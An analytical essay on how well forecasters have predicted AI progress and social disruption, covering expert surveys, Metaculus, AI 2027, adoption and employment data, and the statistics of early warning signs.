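Forecasters predicted AI progress more accurately over shorter periods. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked a set of forecasts for that year. The median forecast was about right for tests of difficult mathematics (FrontierMath) and AI research engineering (RE-Bench), and fairly close for tests of using a computer and repairing software. But it was 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws.

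A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Some of those who discussed Cybench based theirs on how hard the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend in scores. This fits the tournament, where forecasts that simply extended a trend were hard to beat. But people who volunteer to forecast benchmark scores probably follow them closely, so the good results may not apply to experts in general.

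The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who answer new questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In late 2025 the institute asked them about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test drawn from programming contests. The paper that introduced the test earlier that year, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, reported that the best model solved none of these problems without outside tools.

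The median expert predicted a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 per cent by 2030.

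The comparison is uncertain because the hard set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while a score of 14 per cent would have meant about two. A model that solves 14 per cent of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 right about 5 per cent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. Luck becomes somewhat more likely if many models take the test and forecasters look only at the best score.

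A reader of the institute's post pointed out that, before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one hard problem and together had solved three different ones. The best score by a single model therefore rose from one problem to five, while the number of problems solved by at least one model rose only from three to five. The test's makers also keep replacing the problems, so a later set may be harder and later scores may be lower. The institute will still count "at least 33 per cent" as the answer to its question.

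### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, the group that studied discontinuities in older technologies, has surveyed AI researchers about the more distant future since 2016. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimate how likely this is by various years, and AI Impacts combines their answers to find the year by which the chance reaches 50 per cent.

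AI Impacts sent the first survey to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For that survey, it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

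Some respondents received a different question, about when every occupation would be fully automatable. The table shows the two dates side by side.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

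The first date hardly moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a separate team's 2019 survey of 296 researchers gave a similar date, 2060. The first date then moved 12 years earlier in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released during those months. But AI Impacts also went from surveying authors at two conferences to surveying authors at six publishing venues, so part of the shift could reflect the new respondents. The 2019 team went back to some of the people who had answered in 2016, which is a better way to find out whether researchers have changed their minds.

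None of these dates has proved wrong yet, since the event hasn't happened, but the direction of the revisions is still informative. A forecaster who expects her next revision to bring the date closer should bring it closer now, so over many revisions a good forecaster should move in both directions. In these surveys the date came closer all three times. This is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, because three random changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time. It is slightly stronger than that suggests, because each year that passes without such machines rules out the earliest dates and so tends to push the forecast later.

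An older survey complicates the trend. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports what several groups of experts predicted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050, which is earlier than the AI Impacts respondents said in 2016 and close to what they said in 2024. But Müller and Bostrom set a lower standard, a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Combining their survey with the later ones would show the forecast date moving later and then earlier again, but much of that movement would come from the change of definition.

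Wording has just as large an effect within the AI Impacts surveys. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the forecast date 56 to 105 years later, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the latest survey don't know why the gap is so big, though the different definitions and phrasing may explain some of it. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts admitted that its headline date was biased because it left out the answers about occupations.

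AI researchers' answers support 2042 and 2098 equally well as the year they expect machines to surpass people, so a headline with only the first date gives half of the result. I would not use either date for planning without the other.

The surveys also cover nearer milestones, some of which we can check. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026. Students were handing in essays written by ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022, so AI probably reached this milestone a few years earlier than expected. The researchers also expected AI to drive trucks as well as human drivers by about 2027. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents in 2023 gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a website that takes payments, download and fine-tune a language model, and write a song that listeners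 couldn't tell from a popular musician's new work.

These samples may be missing the people who know most about the newest systems. AI companies publish less than they used to at the conferences where AI Impacts looks for respondents, so their staff are probably under-represented. If those staff expect faster progress, which seems likely, a fuller sample would have given earlier dates, though not necessarily more accurate ones.

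### Radiologists and robotaxis

The best-known forecast that overestimated AI's progress came from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

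Radiology grew instead. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the average radiologist earned about $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015, according to an article by Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*. *The New York Times* reported the same year that the Mayo Clinic employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

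Hinton was partly right about what AI would be able to do. It became very good at spotting particular diseases in particular kinds of scan, and American regulators have approved hundreds of such products. But his conclusion about jobs did not follow, because radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and choose and supervise scans. One study that Mousa cites found that radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. If AI had done all the interpretation instantly, a radiologist could have handled about 1.6 times as many cases (1 ÷ 0.64), and a hospital with enough demand would still have wanted all its radiologists.

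If medical schools had taken the advice, they would have caused lasting harm. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so a halt in 2017 would have meant no new radiologists from 2022 onwards, just as demand for them was rising.

Elon Musk made a similarly bold forecast in April 2019, when he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla had none that year and opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Its rival Waymo began offering the public driverless rides in part of Phoenix in October 2020, so the basic capability existed by Musk's date, but on a far smaller scale than he forecast. Musk also had a reason to be optimistic, since the prospect of robotaxis made Tesla's cars more attractive to buyers.

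Musk's forecast doesn't fit the idea that forecasters expect capabilities to arrive later than they do and social effects to arrive sooner. Tesla's cars could not yet drive safely by themselves, so Musk predicted the capability too early as well.

Such examples are also a biased sample, because people remember Hinton's remark and Musk's promise for turning out badly, while forecasts that were too cautious make less entertaining stories. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program a computer to do. Six years later Google announced that its experimental cars had driven themselves 140,000 miles, with people on board to take over if necessary. Anyone who remembered only that forecast would conclude that experts underestimate self-driving cars. To learn how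 often people predicted driverless cars too early, we would need all the forecasts from some period, including the dull ones.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and build superhuman systems by the end of 2027. Its detail makes it unusually easy to check, and in February 2026 the group published grades for its predictions for 2025.

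The authors found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. They had expected the best AI agents to score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by mid-2025. The leading models scored about 75 per cent that August. If everything continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around mid-2029.

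The grades deserve some suspicion because the authors decided how to score their own vaguer claims, though to their credit they published an unflattering result. The grades are also very little evidence about social effects, because most of the scenario's predictions for 2025 concerned AI systems and the companies that build them. A more social prediction, a protest against AI by 10,000 people in Washington, is set in late 2026.

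The authors have changed their minds more than once since then. In the spring of 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that, over the previous three to five months, AI had improved at writing software faster than the group had expected. One author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had thought an AI would need to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, tasks that take a person three years before it could replace a company's programmers. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced this to one year. In November the group published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

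*AI 2027* forecast progress that was too fast for 2025 and, by its authors' own account, too slow for the months that followed. Its error for 2025 was in the opposite direction to the tournament's, I think mainly because of who was forecasting. The members of broad expert panels mostly don't work at the leading AI companies, and they have tended to expect too little progress. Portfolio notes that the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also expects much less progress than the heads of those companies do. *AI 2027*, whose authors include former OpenAI employee Kokotajlo, started from the assumption that AI would soon speed up AI research. A reader who knows whether a forecaster shares that assumption can guess the likely direction of the error, but not its size.

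### Why the Metaculus date moved later

Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who wants to take part. In December 2024 its forecasters gave an even chance that the first general AI system would arrive by 2031, according to Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025). By July 2026, with about 1,900 people taking part, the site showed October 2032. The date had moved later even though AI systems had in the meantime reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad and set new records on most well-known benchmarks.

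Part of the explanation is that the two forecasts were made 19 months apart, in December 2024 and July 2026. The forecast date moved later by only about 15 months, from the middle of 2031 to October 2032, so the expected wait fell slightly, from 6.5 years to 6.2 years.

This is what would happen if forecasters believed that general AI had the same chance of arriving in every year. Suppose that chance is *h*. The time until the probability reaches 50 per cent is then:

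ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − *h*)

If the chance of general AI arriving each year is constant at 10.6 per cent, the median wait is 6.2 years, and it remains 6.2 years for as long as general AI hasn't arrived. The forecast date therefore gets a day later every day, even though nobody has become more pessimistic. Real forecasters don't think this mechanically, and most would say that the yearly chance rises as AI improves. But the example shows that a later date alone isn't evidence that forecasters have lost confidence.

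Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Metaculus will count general AI as having arrived only when a single system can pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, answer questions in a wide range of subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. The date therefore depends on whichever takes longest. If a forecaster expects AI to meet the programming requirement in 2026 and the model car requirement in 2032, an early result in programming doesn't change her date for general AI. Most of the record scores of 2025 and 2026 were in mathematics and software, and they are weak evidence of whether a robot can fit small plastic parts together.

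Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, which doesn't require a robot. In July 2026, its forecast date was August 2028. One of the conditions is passing a form of the Turing test from a contest that no longer runs, so forecasters have to predict both what AI will do and whether the site's staff will accept another test as close enough.

A third possibility is that forecasters had expected even more progress. Scores rose quickly in 2025, for example, but *AI 2027* had predicted that they would rise faster. The crowd also changes as people join the site or stop updating their forecasts. We can't tell from the combined date how much each of these contributed. Metaculus could find out by following the same people over time and asking them for a separate date for each of the four conditions.

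Other groups define general AI in other ways, which makes their dates hard to compare. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median expert's date as 2050, on the condition that such AI arrives before 2100. That is almost 18 years later than the Metaculus date. The panel may well be more sceptical than the Metaculus crowd, but its members were also forecasting a different kind of AI, one that needs no physical skills but has to outperform very good lawyers, editors and accountants.

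The Forecasting Research Institute once misread one of its own survey questions. It had asked panel members to predict how other members would describe the state of AI in a future year, and then reported the answers as the probabilities of different futures. But if 23 per cent of a panel will choose a description, that doesn't mean the description has a 23 per cent chance of being true. A blogger who writes as titotal explained the mistake, and the institute corrected its report, according to the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

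### Social forecasts that nobody can score yet

To test whether people tend to expect AI to change society sooner than it does, we would need many predictions with dates about jobs, schools, families and governments, from people who were not chosen because they had been wrong. A few such collections exist now, but most of their predictions can't be checked for years.

Murphy and colleagues report the panel's median expert as predicting that by 2030 AI will use 7 per cent of US electricity, assist in 18 per cent of US working hours and provide daily companionship for 15 per cent of adults. The median member of the public predicts 10 per cent for working hours. The 2022 tournament also included questions about 2030, such as how many people in rich countries will be in the labour force and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared that general AI exists. The superforecasters gave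 such a declaration a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

One of the first forecasts that can be checked is about entry-level jobs. The institute asked the panel what share of new employees at 15 large technology companies would have a year's experience or less in 2026, 2030 and 2040. The share was 15 per cent in 2019 and 2023 and had fallen to 7 per cent by the time of the survey. The median expert expects it to stay near 7 per cent in all three years. Even if that forecast is right, it won't prove that AI was responsible for the low share. Some panel members mentioned AI when explaining their forecasts, and others pointed to the wider economy.

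Establishing a bias will also take many such questions. If forecasters have no bias, the change should turn out smaller than the median forecast about half the time. Suppose instead that they moderately overestimate how fast society will change, so that it changes less than they predict on 65 per cent of questions. A researcher would need about 85 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this bias at the usual level of statistical significance, and more if the answers tend to be correlated. By mid-2025, the tournament had 38 answers across all its subjects.

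In the few social outcomes that we can already check, forecasters overestimated some changes and missed others. Hinton expected too much change in radiology, but AI companions surprised most observers. A forecasting contest can't reveal the second kind of error unless somebody has thought to ask the question.

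## How to recognise a super-disruptive change early

The disruption will be obvious once AI has changed most areas of social life, but by then it will be too late for a warning. Governments, schools and workers who want time to prepare have to use earlier signs, which are less reliable. For example, a new AI test score is weak evidence about the future of courts or families.

### The order in which indicators move

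Scores on capability tests usually change first, because a company can test a model as soon as it has finished training it. These scores also give many false alarms. AI systems can improve suddenly on one benchmark while their general ability improves steadily, and a system that passes a test may still find few buyers.

Customer payments are better evidence of AI use than investment, which partly reflects optimism because companies build data centres in the hope of future sales. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports figures for October 2026 from Ramp, a payments company with more than 85,000 American clients. That month, 56.8 per cent of them paid for AI. The median client spent about $16 per employee, but among the 1 per cent that spent most, the median was $10,200. Ramp's chief economist estimated that about 1 per cent of the clients provide 80 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue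 from the whole group. A sharp rise in total spending could therefore come from fewer than a thousand firms.

Jobs and prices tend to change after AI use does. Employers may stop replacing people who leave long before they dismiss anyone, so hiring falls before unemployment rises. Prices fall once several suppliers have cut their costs and start to compete. Total output and institutions usually change last, because output covers the whole economy and changing institutions takes laws, budgets and agreement.

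Observers can use this order to make predictions. Customer service departments accounted for 0.8 per cent of AI spending by Ramp's clients in June and 13.3 per cent in October. If AI is taking over this work, adverts for call-centre jobs should fall next, followed by the prices that outsourcing firms charge. If neither has fallen after a year or two, the clients were probably experimenting, or using AI alongside their existing staff.

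The order is only a tendency. The Centre for Future Generations' *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* describes a strike by TikTok's content moderators in Germany in July 2025 over fears that AI was replacing them. Youth unemployment in the EU was falling at the time. The think-tank argues that economy-wide figures lag behind changes inside firms, and that waiting for them could mean missing the chance to act. That is plausible, but anyone can use a lag to explain away a lack of evidence. To make the claim testable, its supporters would have to say how long they expect the lag to last.

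### Why total output is a late indicator

*Against GDP as a Metric for Timelines and Takeoff Speeds* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) argues against relying on economic output, because what matters is the last date on which people can still change how AI turns out. That date may come before AI has noticeably raised growth. For instance, AI might become extremely good at persuasion or AI research while regulation and slow investment keep it out of most of the economy. Kokotajlo showed only that this could happen, but it could, so normal growth figures don't prove that nothing important is going on.

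Suppose AI halves the cost of an activity that makes up 2 per cent of the economy. This saves 1 per cent of output, and if the saving takes five years to arrive, growth rises by about 0.2 percentage points a year. The activity may have changed beyond recognition, but economists could not distinguish its effect from ordinary fluctuations in growth.

We can estimate how long they would need. If growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of *σ* points, and AI raises it by *d* points, the rise exceeds two standard errors after roughly:

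years = (2*σ* ÷ *d*)²

If annual output growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a 1-point rise in average growth takes 16 years to stand out, while a 5-point rise takes less than a year. These figures assume that economists know the earlier average exactly and that each year's growth is independent of the last. Output is therefore a good way to detect an explosion in growth but very poor for detecting anything smaller.

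Measured productivity may even fall at first, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes ten of them off their normal work for two years to redesign its procedures around AI. Sales fall by 10 per cent and hours stay the same, so measured productivity also falls by 10 per cent. The ten are building something valuable, but statisticians don't count new procedures as output. When the ten return to their normal work and sales rise to 20 per cent above the original level, the statistics exaggerate the improvement because they leave out the two years of work that produced it.

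The J-curve, a popular explanation for why AI has not yet raised productivity much, applies only to firms that have invested in adapting their business to AI, and few have. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports that 64 per cent of American firms that use AI changed nothing about their business to use it. Only 15 per cent had built new workflows, and another 15 per cent had trained their staff. Most of these firms, then, either have yet to make the investment or have not found AI useful enough to justify it.

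### How many American firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent said they had used it to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 per cent did. The bureau then began asking about use in "any business function", and the share jumped to about 18 per cent. This was because the new question also covers firms that use AI only for tasks such as drafting emails, not because adoption nearly doubled that month.

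Under the new wording, the share stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It reached 22 per cent in July and 24.6 per cent in the first half of October.

The question changed again after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that the survey adopted the new name on 19 October, with a note giving the old one. In the next results, the share of firms that answered "yes" slipped to 24.2 per cent, while "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* points out that nobody has shown that the new name caused the confusion. If we leave out the firms that didn't know, reported use rose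 from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent, so whether it rose or fell depends on how the analyst treats those firms.

The measured level of AI adoption also depends heavily on who answers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, puts the share of firms using AI at 18 per cent, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that 41 per cent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The figure in the Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) comes from a survey of people who had taken a Goldman Sachs course for small businesses.

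| Who answered | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US firms | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same firms, in proportion to employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Individuals in the US, about their work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, about their firms | Published in early 2026 | 69% |
| US small-business owners who took the course | August 2026 | 86% |

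Someone who cited the rows of this table in order could report explosive growth even if no additional firm had adopted AI. The figures are also compatible with very light use. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but their average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

The growth in use does not meet the working definition of super-disruptive AI, because the figures measure adoption by firms and not whether work, schooling or government has changed. Firms had also largely expected the growth. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9 per cent planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and adoption was in line with this by the end of June. Around the turn of the year, firms expected the share to reach 22 per cent within six months, and it did. The October figure was slightly higher than the 20 to 23 per cent that firms had predicted in the months up to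 May.

### Software and jobs

Software is the best place to look for effects of AI beyond its use, because programmers adopted it early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If the 180 and 30 per cent increases applied to the same projects, each release would now involve about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

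The gap may exist partly because, as Narayanan argues, AI has sped up only the writing of code. Developers may also be putting more into each release, or writing code that they later throw away. Whatever the causes, the finding shows that early indicators can mislead. A forecaster who watched only coding activity would have expected much more new software, while one who watched only downloads would have thought that nothing had happened. Even a tripling of releases would be a change only within software development.

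Most firms report that AI has not changed how many people they employ. The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 per cent said AI had increased it and 2.6 per cent said AI had reduced it. Two years later, the figures were 2.3 and 2.0 per cent, and 95.7 per cent reported no change. Tabarrok says that giving more weight to large employers makes almost no difference to the results.

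In the same survey, among firms where AI had taken over some employees' tasks, the share that said it had taken over "a large number" rose quickly, from 2.4 to 7.1 per cent. But AI had taken over tasks at only about a tenth of the firms that use it, and about a fifth of all American firms use it, so the 7.1 per cent amounts to about one American firm in 700.

The most worrying evidence is the employment gap for young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found this gap in payroll records for *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), and their latest estimate is 19 per cent. They found no widespread displacement, and the gap doesn't contradict the Census figures. If these young workers were 2 per cent of all employees, a 19 per cent gap would amount to less than 0.4 per cent of total employment. A firm that hired one fewer graduate than it would have otherwise might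 also honestly report no effect.

AI may not have caused the fall in young software developers' employment. Their employment peaked in late 2022, when ChatGPT was new and could do little of their work. American interest rates rose steeply that year, a tax change made software development more expensive, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared people within the same firm, so a shock that hit all of a firm's staff equally can't explain the gap they found between younger and older workers, but one that hit junior programmers hardest still could.

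I think AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much. If interest rates fall and firms hire beginners again, the case for AI as the cause will weaken. If the gap spreads to people in their late twenties, and to new occupations soon after AI becomes able to do the work, the case will be much stronger. For now the gap affects one age group in some occupations, which is far short of a change in most areas of social life.

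The survey by Yotzov and colleagues includes forecasts against which a surprise can be measured. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, but on average they expected it to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over the next three. Employees expected employment to rise by 0.5 per cent. If AI reduced employment by 10 per cent, the size of the change would surprise both groups.

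### Warning signs named in advance

A warning sign is more convincing if the observer named it before it appeared, because almost any event can look like an omen afterwards. The National Research Council committee used the word "signpost" for a possible future event that people would recognise and could act on. It listed five for disruptive technologies:

- a technology stops improving in performance, cost or efficiency
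- new applications, especially in a competitive market, depend on a single critical technology
- established producers rely on improving what their customers already value
- customers in a market pay too much for products that are better than they need
- a market's products require deep expertise or great wealth

The last three come from Christensen's theory, and they are more useful for identifying where a disruption might happen than when. Legal advice has required deep expertise for centuries, so we cannot use that sign to distinguish this decade from the last. AI developers depend on a few makers of advanced chips, which fits the second signpost and could prompt somebody to invent a substitute, but that dependence may also last for many years before anything happens.

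The National Research Council committee also recommended tracking how fast an indicator is changing and whether that rate is rising, since acceleration may mean that a disruption is near. By this standard, AI use in American firms deserves attention, because its growth sped up from about 0.4 percentage points a month between mid-December and early May to about 0.9 points a month between then and mid-October.

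But acceleration is hard to measure over short periods. If each survey result has an independent error of size *e*, the difference between two results has an error of about 1.4*e* (√2 × *e*), and the acceleration, which is the difference between two successive differences, has an error of about 2.4*e* (√6 × *e*). If *e* is 0.3 points, the error in the acceleration is about 0.7 points, which is more than use now rises in two weeks. Averaging several surveys reduces the error but delays the warning.

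In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the Census survey that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11 per cent, with a sharp drop at the largest firms, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Under the survey's later, broader question, use at firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October. Because the question had changed, the rise doesn't prove the earlier fall was an error. But anyone who took the fall as the start of a trend would have been badly wrong about the following year.

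Acceleration is also a poor guide to how large a change will be. Any product that spreads along an S-shaped curve, as DVD players did, grows faster and faster until about half of its eventual users have it.

*Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, proposes a more systematic way to choose warning signs. It is named after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. An organiser picks an event to be warned of and asks experts which milestones would come before it. The experts then draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to the others it would make easier. A milestone with many arrows leading out is a canary, because reaching it would speed up progress on many routes at once. Flexible memory is one canary in the paper's map of the way to human-level AI. The paper also includes a map for AI that manipulates voters.

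This improves on a list of signs because the experts have to explain why each sign matters, and other people can dispute a particular arrow. But the map contains only the routes the experts have thought of, so AI could reach the event by another route without any of the warning signs appearing. Experts who share a mistaken theory of intelligence will also tend to draw the same wrong arrows, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

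### Signals in patent texts

Patents offer a way to look for change without asking experts where it will come from. Caskurlu, Hoberg and Phillips (2026), in *New Technology Sectoral Disruptions*, looked for periods when inventors in several related industries suddenly began to write about the same new things. A language model turns each patent's text into 64 numbers, so patents on similar subjects have similar numbers. The researchers averaged these for each industry and month, and compared pairs of industries:

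pair score = average of the 12 monthly similarities − similarity of the two full-year averages

The subtraction removes what the two industries always have in common and leaves what they did at the same time. Suppose there are only two months of data, and two industries whose usual patent subjects have nothing in common. Each industry's patents also cover battery chemistry in one of the two months. The score is 0.05 if this happens in the same month for both industries and −0.2 if it happens in different months. The researchers then added up each industry's scores with its three closest neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours with a higher stock market value.

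They checked the measure against 37 patents that earlier research had identified as breakthroughs. In the industries around each inventor's company, the measure was roughly flat for the five years before the patent, began to rise the year after and peaked in the third year. So the measure tracked the spread of these breakthroughs but did not predict them.

The patent-based measure still changed before most people with money at stake reacted. Share prices began to respond clearly two to six months after the patents needed for the calculation were public, and company insiders bought more shares only after about a year. Caskurlu and colleagues conclude that the disruptions were largely unanticipated. This is uncertain, because investors may instead have earned higher returns as compensation for extra risk. Investors in 1970 also had no language model to read the patents, which may be the only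 reason they were surprised. Once many investors use one, the delay could disappear.

The method has further limits for AI. It uses granted patents, which typically come a couple of years after the application, and AI companies keep many of their best methods secret. It would also give many false alarms if we used it to predict an upheaval in most areas of social life, because the measure rises several times in a decade for changes in plastics or telecommunications.

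### Why most alarms will be false

Even a fairly good sign is usually wrong about a rare event. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5 per cent chance that a super-disruptive change will begin within five years. She watches for a sign that appears in 80 per cent of cases when such a change is coming and in 20 per cent of cases when it is not. In 1,000 cases like this, the change would be coming in 50, and the sign would appear in 40 of them. It would also appear in 190 of the other 950. When she sees the sign, the probability is therefore:

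40 ÷ (40 + 190) ≈ 17 per cent

The sign more than triples the probability, but about five in six alarms would still be false. If a different sign with the same accuracy also appears, 32 of the 40 true cases and 38 of the 190 false ones remain, and the probability rises to 46 per cent.

| What the forecaster has seen | Probability of a super-disruptive change |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| One sign | 17% |
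| Two independent signs | 46% |
| Three independent signs | 77% |
| One sign has appeared and another has failed to | 5% |

She should also record the signs that fail to appear. As the last row shows, a missing sign of this quality exactly cancels one that has appeared, so reporting only the signs that appear makes the change seem more likely than it is.

The signs also need to be independent, so that whatever causes a false alarm in one does not tend to cause one in the other. Signs from AI are often not independent. Suppose that excitement about AI raises both investment and the number of firms that say they use it. After a rise in investment, reported use might rise in 90 per cent of the true cases but also in half of the false ones. The two signs together would raise the probability to only 27 per cent instead of 46. If reported use always rose when investment did, it would add no information.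 A better pair would draw on different kinds of evidence, such as payroll records and the number of cases that reach the courts.

A long list of signs makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent signs, each with a 20 per cent false-alarm rate, about four would appear even if no change were coming, and the chance of at least one would be almost 99 per cent. The forecaster should therefore decide in advance how many signs must appear before she raises the alarm. Making each sign stricter also helps more than making it more sensitive. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 20 to 5 per cent raises the probability of a change after one sign to 46 per cent, while raising the hit rate to 100 per cent brings it only to 21 per cent.

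An alarm that is probably false can still justify action. If preparations cost a government $1 billion and would save $10 billion should the change come, they are worthwhile when the probability of the change exceeds 10 per cent. A measure that costs $5 billion for the same benefit needs a probability above 50 per cent. If the probability is 17 per cent, the government should make the $1 billion preparations but wait for more signs before spending the $5 billion.

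There are too few past cases of super-disruptive change to estimate the true hit and false-alarm rates for AI, but the calculation is still useful for testing an argument. Someone might think the employment gap for young workers is 80 per cent likely if a super-disruptive change is coming and, given the interest rates and the tax change, 40 per cent likely if it is not. The gap should then raise their estimate of the chance of such a change from 5 per cent to about 10. Anyone who claims that the gap is much stronger evidence than this has to explain why the other causes would have been unlikely to produce it.

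### Preparing without naming a date

Scenarios are a way to prepare for changes whose probability nobody can estimate well. CFG built five for AI from two uncertainties: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer or many control the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two endings, and the ten endings range from a plateau in which AI settles into useful but narrow roles to a world in which AI systems seize power. CFG intends officials to test policies against all of them and look for ones that work in most.

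Planners can use this kind of test to find out what would break if a change came sooner than planned. The Centre for Future Generations suggests assuming that half of all knowledge work becomes automatable in three to five years, instead of the 20 to 25 years that planners commonly assume. If a country lost two million jobs over 25 years, 80,000 people a year would need benefits and retraining. Over four years, it would be 500,000 a year. An employment office can check whether it could handle that many people without knowing when, or whether, they will come.

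Scenarios also provide warning signs, since each includes early steps that people can check. In CFG's plateau scenario, progress has largely stalled by late 2026 and investors have stopped paying for ever larger data centres. Neither had happened by then, so officials who had prepared mainly for a plateau had reason to reconsider the other scenarios. The plateau scenario also had coding agents becoming routine in software teams by mid-2026. This did happen, but CFG expected rapid progress in coding in its faster scenarios too, so it is little help in working out which path we are on.

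Vivid stories can also mislead. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that experts who worked through many scenarios judged too many of them likely, so that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. The choice of scenarios matters too. CFG considers futures without disruption unlikely and offers no business-as-usual scenario, so an official who used only its scenarios would never test a policy against the possibility that AI changes little, even though 95.7 per cent of American firms were still reporting no effect on employment in early 2026.

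Forecasts can also be updated continuously. The forecaster estimates, say every month, the probability that a named event will happen within the next year, and revises it as signs appear. If her estimate rises from 5 per cent to 17 and then to 46, that is a warning, even if she doesn't know when the event will happen. The National Research Council committee called such a system "persistent" and wanted it to keep old forecasts so that people could measure which methods had worked. The committee also wanted tools to find weak signals, which are early hints of change that become convincing only in combination, and contributions from young researchers as well as established experts.

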